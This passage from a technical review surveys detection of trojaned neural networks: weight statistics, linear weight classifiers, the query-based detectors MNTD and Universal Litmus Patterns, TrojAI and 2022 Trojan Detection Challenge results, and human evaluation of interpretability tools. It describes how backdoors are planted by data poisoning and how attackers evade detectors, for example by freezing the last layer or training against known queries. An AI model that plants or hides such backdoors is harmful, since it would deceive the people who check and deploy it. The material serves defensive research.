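An attacker who knows about the test can train against it. Fields and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that grew with the gap between the target's average weight and the average of all the weights. This hid the outlier, but it lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 97.6 to 95.8 per cent and the attack success rate from 99.1 to 98.3 per cent. It also left a new trace, because training reduced the penalty by moving many of the target's weights to the same small negative value, which is easy to see on a plot. But a defender would have to know to look for that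 trace, and would find 95.8 per cent accuracy suspicious only if they knew what accuracy to expect.

The more serious problem is that a trojaned network's row sum is sometimes normal even when nobody has tried to disguise it. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the Q-test on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean networks with a wider range of designs and triggers. Even with its threshold tuned for each combination of design and dataset, the test detected only 64 per cent of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the clean ones. The results depended heavily on the design. The test detected every trojaned GoogleNet traffic-sign network with no false alarms, but it failed on PreactResNet-18.

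To explain this, Yu and colleagues treat the features of a triggered picture as the ordinary features $f(x)$ plus a shift $\delta$ caused by the trigger. For the trojan to work, the target class $t$ has to beat every other class $j$ by some margin $\Delta$:

$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot f(x) \;+\; (w_t - w_j)\cdot\delta \;+\; (b_t - b_j) \;\ge\; \Delta$$

Here $w$ is a row of weights and $b$ is the bias, a constant that the layer adds to a class's score. Training can satisfy this in several ways. If the trigger causes a large shift, the target's weights tend to grow too, and the row sum rises as Fields and colleagues described. If the shift is small, training may adjust only the weights that respond to it, or raise the bias instead. In a network with 512 features, for example, raising a single weight from 0.1 to 5 would increase the row's average by less than 0.01. Yu and colleagues found a ResNet-18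 in which the target's average weight looked ordinary but its bias was the largest of any class.

The paper's own detector, DFBScanner, therefore calculates 62 indicators from the last layer, including each row's average, spread, length as a vector, bias and difference in direction from the other rows. It combines some of these into a score for each class, then compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern in clean networks. On the same 1,410 networks, it caught 97 per cent of the trojans with 1 per cent false alarms, and took about a millisecond per network. Neural Cleanse did worse than the plain Q-test on these networks, many of which had triggers that were not patches. It caught 45 per cent of the trojans according to the paper's total, or 58 per cent if one adds up the paper's figures for the separate datasets.

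To get this improvement over the Q-test, Yu and colleagues trained another 160 clean and 864 trojaned networks and used them to choose the indicators and the threshold. The best version used a different selection for each combination of design and dataset. This makes the detector close to a meta-classifier, though each of its indicators still has a plain meaning.

An attacker can also evade DFBScanner by training a clean network, freezing its last layer and then training the trojan into the layers below. DFBScanner caught only 12 per cent of such networks on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 per cent on traffic signs. The method lowered the networks' accuracy by two to three percentage points and the attack's success rate by eight to nine points, losses that many attackers would accept.

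*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) instead looks for a sign of the trojan in the early layers. The researchers first studied trojaned vision transformers (networks that cut a picture into pieces and process them together) whose triggers they knew. They found that one direction in the network's internal activations controlled the trojan. For barely visible triggers spread over the whole picture, such as WaNet's slight warp, this direction reached the class-determining part of the network several layers earlier than it did for a trigger confined to one patch of the picture.

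That suggested a test that needs no trigger. Each class has a direction in the last layer that the network uses to compute its score. If a trojan creates a shortcut, some early layer should already be writing strongly along the target class's direction. The test measures this alignment for every class and flags the network if the top class is far ahead of the second. It easily detected WaNet and another faint trigger, BPP. A third, SSBA, was borderline, and the test failed completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. These failures fit the explanation, since the network recognises a patch trigger in later layers. Interpretability research therefore produced a working weight detector, though only for some trojans, and the detector's results varied with the researchers' choice of threshold and number of layers.

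### Summary statistics from every layer

A trojan that doesn't change the last layer must still change some weights elsewhere. Reese and colleagues describe a program from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), one of the TrojAI contractors, that calculates a long list of statistics for each layer. A trained classifier then finds the statistics that differ between clean and trojaned models, so the team didn't have to predict where the weights would change.

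The simplest statistics ignore how the weights are arranged. They include the minimum, maximum, mean, median and spread, as well as how lopsided the distribution is and how heavy its tails are. Other statistics treat a layer as a matrix. Its norms measure the overall size of its weights, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches inputs along its main directions. From the singular values, the program can compute the stable rank, which is the sum of their squares divided by the square of the largest. A layer with singular values 3, 3 and 3 has a stable rank of 3, while one with 6, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of about 1.06 because one direction dominates. The method doesn't depend on a trojan appearing as one such dominant direction.

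A convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, for example 64 filters of 3 × 7 × 7 weights, which the program has to flatten into a matrix before it can calculate singular values. The singular values depend on how the program flattens the array, for example as 64 × 147, but the mean and spread of the weights don't. The program can also calculate statistics for each channel separately, which is more sensitive to small local changes but produces many more numbers.

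The row of statistics for each network then goes into a random forest or boosted trees. Both are collections of decision trees, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the largest weight in layer 4 above 0.8?" In a random forest, the trees are built independently and vote. In boosting, each new tree concentrates on the errors left by the earlier ones. The ICSI results, apart from the object-detection round in which the method scored 0.75, were as follows:

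| Round | AUC | Cross-entropy | Minutes for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 14: game-playing agents | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 15: language models | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 |
| 16: game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 |
| 17: malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 |
| 18: malware detectors | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 |

The same kind of statistics worked on malware detectors, game-playing agents and networks that process text. This is an advantage over trigger inversion, which needs a new search for each kind of input.

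But in round 18 the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.72, even though the networks did the same general job as those in the first two malware rounds, 12 and 17. The cross-entropy of 0.97 is worse than a detector would get by always answering 50 per cent. Reese and colleagues attribute high cross-entropies in this method to occasional mistakes made with high confidence. A user who had seen only the results from rounds 12 and 17 would have had no reason to expect such mistakes.

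### Fitting a classifier to the weights themselves

Summary statistics discard most of the information in a network. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tests whether the weights themselves can be given to a logistic regression instead. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, sums the results and converts the total into a probability. A network may have a hundred million weights, while the training set has only about a hundred networks, so most of the work is preparing the weights.

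In most TrojAI rounds, the builders made all the networks of one design by further training the same public network. The first step is to subtract the public network's weights, which leaves only what this further training changed. For the age-detection network that the Q-test missed, such a comparison would have revealed the rise.

Subtraction alone doesn't affect whether a straight boundary can separate the two groups, because it shifts every network by the same amount. It helps when combined with the second step, in which the program divides the changes in each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by their standard deviation. After this step, two networks that changed in the same pattern look identical, even if one changed twice as much. Without the subtraction, the division would mostly rescale the weights that both networks inherited.

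The third step selects tensors. The program fits a small logistic regression to each tensor separately, tests each regression on held-out networks and keeps the 25 tensors that do best. Without this step, an embedding table with 20 million weights could crowd out a normalisation layer with 64, even if the normalisation layer were more informative.

The fourth step selects individual weights. For each one, the program calculates the AUC of a detector that uses that weight alone. Suppose one weight's prepared values are −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 in three clean networks and 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1 in three trojaned ones. If each clean network is paired with each trojaned one, the trojaned value is higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A weight with an AUC of 0.11 would be equally useful, because its value would be lower in the trojaned network in eight of the nine pairs. The program therefore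 ranks the weights by their AUC's distance from 0.5 and keeps the top 1,000. With only six networks, one weight in ten would separate the groups perfectly by chance, so the method needs far more networks.

Finally, the program fits a logistic regression to the 1,000 weights, with a penalty on large coefficients. It sets the strength of the penalty by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the training networks and choosing the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on them. The developers submitted this method to the TrojAI leaderboard and compared it with the best entry from anyone else. Cross-entropy is in brackets:

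| Round | Linear classifier | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | 0.96 (0.26) | 0.96 (0.17) |
| 11: image classification | 0.99 (0.10) | 0.96 (0.29) |
| 14: game-playing agents | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.07) |
| 15: question answering | 0.97 (0.25) | 0.99 (0.34) |
| 16: game-playing agents | 0.89 (0.69) | 1.00 (0.06) |

These results complicate the claim that trigger inversion was the most successful approach. In the image-classification round, SRI's inversion method scored 0.86, well below the linear classifier's 0.99. In the object-detection round, Purdue's inversion method matched the linear classifier on AUC and had a better cross-entropy. The linear method used the same procedure in every round, while its rivals generally adapted theirs. But its developers submitted seven variants and present the most reliable one as the standard version, which makes the method look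 slightly better than if they had chosen one variant beforehand. It also failed on round 13, where the test networks had different triggers from the training networks, and in round 16 its cross-entropy was no better than that of predicting a 50 per cent chance of a trojan for every network.

Leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 on object detection and from 0.97 to 0.90 on question answering. It did not change the AUC on the game-playing agents, which had been trained from random weights. Leaving out tensor selection lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.07 in four of the five rounds.

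A LoRA adapter is a small set of weight changes trained on top of an unchanged language model, so a classifier can examine the changes without first subtracting the original weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that statistics of these changes perfectly separated clean from trojaned adapters in held-out tests on three families of language model. It leaves testing against attackers who try to evade the detector to future work.

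### Reordering the hidden units

The linear classifier assumes that the weight at a given position does the same job in every network. This is probably roughly true of networks that start from the same public weights, but it may not be true of networks that start from different random weights, because the hidden units in a layer have no natural order.

Take a tiny network with one input and two hidden units. The first unit multiplies the input by 3, applies a ReLU and sends the result on with weight 2. The second multiplies by −1, applies a ReLU and sends the result on with weight 5:

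$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

If the two units swap places, the first layer's weights become (−1, 3) instead of (3, −1) and the second layer's become (5, 2) instead of (2, 5), but the network computes the same function. Even a layer with ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders. When two networks order their units differently, a classifier that compares them position by position is comparing unrelated weights.

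*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* addresses this by sorting the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both versions of the small network then have (−1, 3) in the first layer and (2, 5) in the second. In every network, position 5,000 holds the 5,000th smallest weight, whatever the order of the units. A sorted tensor in effect describes the distribution of its weights in detail, including the minimum, median and maximum that the ICSI program calculates.

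Sorting also loses information. A network that pairs 3 with 5 and −1 with 2 computes a different function from the one above but has the same sorted weights. The linear-classification paper compares the two versions on networks from the 2022 competition, which started from random weights, and on the networks of round 11, which did not:

| Networks | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
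| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | shared | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | shared | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | shared | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The results mostly fit this explanation. For the traffic-sign transformers, the unsorted classifier did no better than guessing, and sorting raised the AUC to 0.90. For the ResNets of round 11, the weights' positions carried useful information, and sorting destroyed some of it. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the sorted version still scored 0.99 on the leaderboard for all of round 11. The question-answering round is better evidence that sorting can do harm, because sorting lowered the leaderboard score there from 0.97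 to 0.81.

The order of the units cannot explain every result. The unsorted classifier reached 1.0 on the CIFAR-100 networks and on the round 14 agents, although both started from random weights. The clean and trojaned networks must therefore have differed at fixed positions or across whole tensors.

SRI tried a more ambitious solution, a neural network whose output cannot depend on the order of the units. Reese and colleagues explain the principle with a formula in three inputs, which normally has 13 coefficients when it includes terms up to squares and products. If reordering the inputs must not change the result, many coefficients must be equal, and only 4 can vary freely. A classifier built this way has fewer free parameters to learn from a limited number of labelled networks.

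This approach rarely led the contests. Most versions read histograms of the weights and singular values because the raw weights took too much memory. Ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. These versions scored 0.98 on one round of game-playing agents but only 0.68 on the round 11 image classifiers. On small malware detectors, where the raw weights did fit, using them instead of histograms raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.80.

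SRI got better results by feeding the classifier the gradients of the weights on inputs that carried candidate triggers, instead of the weights themselves. The AUC rose to 0.90 on the image classifiers and 0.91 on the malware detectors. The candidate triggers seem to have revealed a signal that was hard to see in the weights alone, but using them gives up the main advantage of weight analysis, which is that it needs no inputs.

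### Norms that work for no known reason

Weight size did not distinguish the trojaned ResNets of round 11 from the clean ones. One might expect trojaned networks to have larger weights, because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tests this by calculating the Frobenius norm of every tensor (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and averaging the norms for each network. The averages for clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that classifying networks by them gave an accuracy of 0.5, the same as chance.

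The developers then gave the same norms to a random forest, with one number per tensor instead of a single average. The forest labelled held-out networks with 0.64 accuracy. They call the norms "somewhat discriminative" and acknowledge that they have no strong justification for why the norms should work.

The forest could succeed where the average failed because differences between layers can cancel out in an average. Suppose that clean networks have norms of 10 and 10 in two layers, and trojaned ones have 11 and 9. The average is 10 in both cases, but a tree can separate them using the first layer alone. Real differences are presumably smaller and involve combinations of many layers. The example does not explain why planting a trojan should increase the norm of one layer and reduce that of another.

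The final-layer signature has an explanation of this kind. From what the trojan has to do, researchers can predict which row will change and in which direction, and identify the target class. When the test misses the age-detection network, or a network where the bias rises instead, they can find out why and add another measurement. The forest has no comparable explanation. Its accuracy of 0.64 might come from detecting the trojan itself or a side effect of how the contest builders trained trojaned networks. Both are equally useful in a contest, because the hidden test networks usually come from the same builders, but a buyer whose network comes from somewhere else can rely only on signs of the trojan itself.

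The same doubt applies to the linear classifier, even though its formula fits on one line. The formula shows which 1,000 weights the classifier uses and the coefficient of each, but not what any of those weights does in the network. The last-layer signature can't always be the reason the classifier succeeds, because the method has to leave out the last layer when networks of the same design have different numbers of classes, and so last layers of different sizes. Reese and colleagues say the ICSI statistics provide interpretable insights into how a trojan affects the weights, but they acknowledge in their list of limitations that weight-based methods may not explain why they flag a particular pattern.

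Researchers can investigate afterwards how a classifier recognised a trojan, at least in very small networks. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a language model reads the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights and judges whether they contain a trojan. The researchers set one type of weight matrix at a time to zero and measured the change in AUC to see which types the judgement depends on. They also compared clean and trojaned networks directly and found a signature of one type of trojan in the matrices that carry information between input positions.

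## How can a classifier recognise a trojan from a model's answers?

Some buyers rent access to a network over the internet and never get its weights. They send it inputs and receive a probability for each class. A meta-classifier can use these answers instead of the weights, just as others use attribution or attention measurements. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents one such detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). It sends ten fixed inputs to a network and uses the answers to estimate how likely the network is to contain a trojan.

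### Training on shadow models

To get labelled examples for MNTD, the defender first collects a small set of clean data for the same task and trains thousands of networks on it, which Xu and colleagues call shadow models. Half are clean and differ only in their random starting weights. The other half contain trojans, which the defender plants by poisoning the data. In the tests, the defender had 2 per cent of the original training data and the attacker had 50 per cent, so the shadow models were often much worse at the task. On CIFAR-10 they were 39 per cent accurate, compared with 61 per cent for the networks under test.

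The defender doesn't know what trojan to expect, so each trojaned shadow model gets a different one, drawn at random. Xu and colleagues call this jumbo learning. For a picture $x$, the program computes the triggered version as

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big)$$

The mask $m$ and the pattern $t$ work as they do in Neural Cleanse, and $\alpha$ is the share of the original picture that shows through. If a pixel has the value 0.2 and the trigger's value there is 1, the pixel becomes 1 when $\alpha = 0$, as under an opaque sticker, and 0.28 when $\alpha = 0.9$, as under a faint overlay. The program also picks the target class at random and poisons between 5 and 50 per cent of the data. About four in five of the shadow models for pictures had a small square trigger, and the rest had a faint pattern over the whole picture.

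MNTD then gives every shadow model the same ten inputs, called queries. If the task has ten classes, a model returns ten numbers for each query, and MNTD joins all 100 into a row. A small neural network learns to tell the rows of clean models from those of trojaned ones.

Random queries are a poor choice because clean and trojaned networks give similar answers to most inputs. MNTD therefore tunes the queries and the classifier together:

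$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_{10},\,\theta}\;\sum_i L\big(\mathrm{META}([f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_{10})];\theta),\; b_i\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is a shadow model, $b_i$ is its label, and $\theta$ denotes the weights of the classifier META. The queries start as random noise, and a gradient search adjusts them to reduce the classifier's error. Trigger inversion uses the same kind of search to flip one network's answers, whereas MNTD looks for inputs on which two groups of networks answer differently. Tuning the queries requires the weights of the shadow models, which the defender has. From the network under test, the defender needs only its answers to the finished queries.

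Xu and colleagues used 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models for each task. They tested the detector on 256 trojaned networks for each type of attack and 256 clean ones, with these AUC scores:

| Task | MNTD, patch | MNTD, overlay | Neural Cleanse, patch | Neural Cleanse, overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
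| Spoken commands | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Electricity use (home or business) | 0.98 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 0.89 | – | – | – |

For the sound and electricity data, a "patch" is a short stretch of altered signal, and for the film reviews it is one or two added words. The electricity and review tasks have only two classes, too few for Neural Cleanse to look for an outlier. A program can't adjust words gradually, so for the reviews MNTD tuned the numerical vectors that represent words and fed them directly into the network, which required more access than the other tasks did.

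The trojaned shadow models help the classifier a great deal. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of it on clean models alone, to flag any network that looked different from them. This version scored 1.00 for overlay triggers on the electricity data, but only 0.62 for patch triggers on digits, and it did no better than guessing on film reviews.

### Trojans left out of training

The trojans in the main test came from roughly the same mix as those in the shadow models, although no exact setting appeared in both. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested MNTD on kinds of trojan that were not in the mix, and on shadow models trained with substitute data:

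| Difference from the main test | AUC, digits | AUC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Large triggers, such as an apple, a heart or a watermark | 0.97–1.00 | 0.89–0.98 |
| A trigger that changes each class to the next one | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A trojan added by retraining a finished network | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A trojan that stays inactive until the user retrains the network | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Shadow models trained on a different collection of pictures | 0.99–1.00 | 0.83–0.94 |

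In the last row, the substitute for CIFAR-10 had no airplanes or horses, so the shadow models learned from pictures of rockets and camels instead. MNTD still detected most of the trojans.

The meta-classifier did less well on network designs it hadn't been trained on. Xu and colleagues used six designs for telling dogs from cats, training the meta-classifier on five and testing it on the sixth. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, but each test had only 32 networks, so the differences between designs may be due to chance.

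These results are strong, but they don't quite support the claim that MNTD makes no assumptions about the attack. Whoever chooses the mix of shadow trojans is assuming something about future trojans. All the picture triggers in these tests replaced pixels or blended a fixed pattern into them, and none applied a photo filter or slightly warped the picture. Xu and colleagues accept that a new kind of trojan might have to be added to the mix.

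An attacker who has the queries and the meta-classifier can also train a trojaned network to give answers that the classifier accepts as clean. Every trojan built this way escaped MNTD. Xu and colleagues responded by giving the meta-classifier random weights, tuning only the queries and keeping both secret. Attackers who knew this procedure but not the random weights did worse, and MNTD's AUC against them was between 0.76 and 0.97.

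### Learned images as queries

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) arrived at nearly the same design in *Universal Litmus Patterns*. They also optimise up to ten inputs together with a classifier that takes the joined outputs. Their inputs are always images, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels keeps them smooth. The classifier uses each network's raw class scores rather than its probabilities. During training, they randomly switch off parts of the labelled networks so that the images don't fit one network design too closely.

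The labelled networks differ more. Kolouri and colleagues trained theirs on full datasets, so they performed well, and they drew twenty triggers by hand instead of sampling thousands. Ten triggers appeared in the training networks and the other ten in the test networks. Each trojan also worked on only one source class, which makes it harder to find by trigger inversion. The AUC scores with ten queries were:

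| Networks | Random noise as queries | Neural Cleanse variant | Learned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG design | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet design | 0.58 | – | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 0.54 | – | 0.92 |

For the traffic signs, the test networks also used new combinations of source and target classes, which makes the results of 0.90 and 0.96 more impressive. The comparison with Neural Cleanse is less informative because Kolouri and colleagues wrote their own variant. It was given the trigger's size and judged each network by how well the best patch worked, whereas the original method tests for unusually small masks.

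The learned images were sensitive to trigger size. A detector trained on 7 by 7 triggers scored 0.83 on networks with 5 by 5 triggers, and the reverse test gave 0.80.

### The cost of preparation

As with other meta-classifiers, almost all the work comes before the first scan.

| Method | Preparation for each task | One scan | Access to the scanned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 4,096 shadow models, about 14 hours for digits | 10 queries, 2.6 milliseconds | Class probabilities, plus the word-vector layer for text |
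| Universal Litmus Patterns | 800 to 1,000 labelled networks | Up to 10 queries, 10 to 20 milliseconds | Raw class scores |
| Neural Cleanse | None | 57 seconds for digits in Xu and colleagues' test | Weights |

MNTD takes 14 hours to prepare for digit networks, and Neural Cleanse could scan about 860 of them in that time. The preparation is worthwhile for a marketplace that checks many networks for the same task, but not for a buyer with one network. Xu and colleagues found that 256 shadow models already gave good results, and at 12 seconds each these take about 50 minutes to train. With that shorter preparation, MNTD saves time overall after around 55 networks. But the digit networks are tiny, and preparation takes longer for networks that take longer to train. Each new task also requires a new set of shadow models.

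### Do ordinary inputs reveal a trojan?

Neither method requires the defender to know the trigger. The usual explanation is that a trojan slightly changes a network's answers even when no trigger is present, because the network uses many of the same weights for every input. Suppose a clean network gives three classes the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 on a query, and a trojaned one gives 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15. Both choose the first class, so an accuracy test wouldn't distinguish them. The extra 0.05 wouldn't be suspicious in a single network, since two clean networks can easily differ by that much. But if trojaned networks tend to give some unlikely class too much probability, a classifier trained on thousands of labelled networks can learn the pattern.

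The two papers only partly demonstrate this. The best evidence comes from Kolouri and colleagues, who reached an AUC of 0.94 on digits with a single image of random noise that contained no planted trigger. On their other networks, noise gave AUCs between 0.50 and 0.68. They also poisoned the training data heavily, with one poisoned picture for every two clean ones. When they reduced this to one in a hundred on the digits, accuracy with noise fell to almost 60 per cent, while accuracy with the learned images stayed above 95 per cent. So a trojan can shift a model's answers to arbitrary inputs, but the shift may be too small to use unless the attacker poisoned a lot of the data. Xu and colleagues also found that leaving out the tuning lowered the AUC by as much as 30 percentage points. Neither paper tests ordinary clean pictures as queries.

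The tuned queries may work because they resemble triggers. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each of their images becomes a collection of many triggers, to which a trojaned network is likely to respond. Xu and colleagues noticed that their tuned digit queries concentrated on small local patterns, and speculate that this is because most of the shadow trojans had small local triggers. A query would not have to contain the exact trigger, since random triggers quite often set off a trojan unless the attacker has trained the network to ignore wrong ones, according to the *Tracks* page of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge.

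If this explanation is right, MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns are closer to trigger inversion than they appear. They look for a few inputs that partly activate many trojans, whereas trigger inversion looks for one input that fully activates a particular trojan. Neither paper tests the explanation directly. One test would be to remove the trigger-like patches from the queries and measure the AUC again.

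### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used trojans that should be harder to recognise from answers. According to *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, the organisers trained the trojans into clean networks, with penalties that kept the trojaned networks similar to clean ones. They also trained the networks to behave normally on inputs with a wrong trigger. In the detection track, half the trojans had patches as triggers and half had patterns blended into the whole picture.

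The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, divided equally into training, validation and test sets. They covered digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and traffic signs. Two further tracks had 2,000 networks each, all of them trojaned. In one, teams had to name the target class, and in the other they had to mark the trigger's position and shape. In total, 70 teams submitted entries across the contest. The three best entries in each track and the organisers' baselines scored as follows:

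| Entry | Detection (AUC) | Target class (accuracy) | Trigger position and shape (overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.9998 (Exness) | 98.6% (HRI) | 28.4% (HRI) |
| Second place | 0.9996 (QCRI) | 96.2% (PurdueRutgers) | 28.1% (PurdueRutgers) |
| Third place | 0.995 (HRI) | 95.5% (Exness) | 11.1% (Exness) |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| ABS | 0.629 | 41.6% | – |

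MNTD's score of 0.634 is far below its average of 0.97 in its developers' own tests. A poor implementation is an unlikely reason, because three of those developers also helped write the contest report. The contest supplied only 250 training networks per dataset, but MNTD had previously done well with about that many shadow models. The design of the trojans is a more plausible cause, since all the organisers' baselines did much worse on these trojans than on ordinary ones. These networks had learned to ignore approximate triggers, so the result fits the idea that MNTD's queries act as approximate triggers. It doesn't prove that idea, because the penalties that kept the networks close to clean ones would also make their answers harder to tell apart from those of clean networks.

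The winning detector, from the Exness team, was also a meta-classifier, but its input was the model's weights. The team calculated simple statistics for each layer and trained simple regression models on them, which worked well on the digits and both sets of photographs. It also used trigger inversion. Most winning teams used different methods for different datasets. PurdueRutgers, which came second in the other two tracks, combined K-Arm with another trigger-inversion program. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* later applied its linear classifier to the same four datasets.

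The contest rules helped teams in ways that a buyer could not count on. According to the website of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), teams could use any feature of the trained weights and look for patterns across all the test networks, for instance by clustering them. They could not train extra networks, so every team had the same labelled examples.

In a separate track, teams planted trojans intended to evade the baseline detectors. The baselines did find these trojans harder to detect, but the best new detectors still ranked every network correctly in a final round with such trojans.

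Reconstructing triggers was much harder than labelling networks or naming target classes. The organisers scored it by dividing the area where the predicted and real triggers overlap by the total area they cover. This measure is strict. If the real trigger is a 4 by 4 pixel square and the prediction is the same square moved one pixel down and one to the right, they share 9 pixels out of 23 and the score is 39 per cent. The winning method's score of 28.4 per cent therefore means it often found roughly the right place, and according to the report, its predictions did overlap the real trigger most of the time.

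An overlap score can't be compared directly with an AUC, and it ignores the trigger's colours and whether the recovered patch works. Still, teams that could identify almost every trojaned network, and nearly always name its target class, could not reliably outline the trigger's rectangle in a small image, even though they had 500 training networks with the correct rectangles marked and knew that every test network contained a trojan.

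## How do interpretability tools do on planted trojans?

The 2022 contest tested whether programs could outline a trigger, while *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) tested whether people could recognise one from pictures made by interpretability tools. Casper and colleagues used trojans because whoever plants a trojan knows what a tool should find. If a tool suggests that an ordinary network mistakes forks for insects, it is hard to check whether that explains any of the network's errors. Casper and colleagues trained a network to label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada, so they could tell whether a tool had found the fault.

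### Twelve trojans in one network

The network was a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Casper and colleagues planted twelve trojans in it by training it for two more passes through a poisoned version of the data. Four of the triggers are patches (a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry) that each cover about 8 per cent of the picture. Another four are styles, which repaint the whole photograph in the texture of jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. The other four are objects that already appear in some of the photographs (forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts), so the researchers only had to change labels to plant these trojans.

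They poisoned one picture in 3,000 for each patch or style and about one in 1,500 for each object. The patches and styles work on 82 to 100 per cent of pictures, but the objects work on only 31 to 43 per cent. Half of the patches and styles affect pictures from only one class. The green star, for example, makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. The poisoning lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 percentage points. A person can name all twelve of these triggers, whereas many in the detection contests were faint patterns or coloured polygons.

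### Attribution tools against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tried 16 feature attribution tools, which mark the influential parts of a picture. They ran them on pictures that already contained a patch trigger. This was a large advantage, because a user with such a picture could find the clownfish just by looking.

Ten of the tools use gradients, and the other six change or hide parts of the picture and measure the effect. For each of 100 pictures, the researchers calculated the correlation between each tool's map and a map that is 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 everywhere else. A perfect map would score 1, and a map that marked the whole patch plus an equal area of background would score about 0.68. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in the picture without using the network.

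Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one area of the picture at a time and records how much the network's output changes. Five other tools did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. This is a poor result, because the edge detector has no information about the trojan. Occlusion's success may not carry over to other trojans, because it is well suited to finding a single compact patch. Casper and colleagues note that it tends to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and groups of features that act together.

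### Pictures for people to read

Feature synthesis doesn't need a picture that contains the trigger, but the user has to choose which output to investigate. Casper and colleagues used the correct target class for each trojan. They made 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. Seven of the methods came from earlier work and two were new:

| Method | How it makes a picture | Result with people |
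|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Searches for a mask and pattern that cause the target class | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation from waves (two versions) | Adjusts a sum of waves to excite the target class or an inner neuron | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation from a small network (two versions) | Trains a small network that computes each pixel's colour | Among the best for the target class, worse for inner neurons |
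| Adversarial patch | Adjusts the pixels of a patch that works in many positions | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | Adjusts the internal values of an image generator until its output works as a patch | Among the best |
| The same with a retrained generator (new) | Trains the generator to produce many such patches | Among the best |
| SNAFUE (new) | Finds real photographs that affect the network much as the synthetic patches do | Among the best |

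SNAFUE searches 265,457 photographs and photograph fragments for the 300 whose activations inside the network are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. It then pastes these into test pictures and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target class.

The survey had 1,000 participants. A separate group of 100 saw the pictures from each of the nine methods, and the remaining 100 people saw all nine sets. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. With the best single method, they were right 49 per cent of the time. If everyone who recognised the trigger chose correctly and everyone else guessed, about 42 per cent recognised it. No method worked for the style trojans. The people who saw all nine sets did best overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

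Casper and colleagues also replaced the people with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. CLIP did worse than they had, which suggests that synthesis tools would have lost some accuracy if they had been automated, as the TrojAI contests required.

The survey was easier than a real investigation because the network was known to contain trojans, the researchers knew the target classes, and the right answer was always on the list. But twelve trojans in one network is a small sample, and Casper and colleagues say that failing their test isn't necessarily strong evidence against a tool. They also had a stake in the ranking, because the two new methods build on robust feature-level adversaries, which Casper had helped to invent two years earlier. TABOR also started at a disadvantage, because its inventors had already struggled to recover larger and more complex triggers.

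### Why a working trigger can be hard to read

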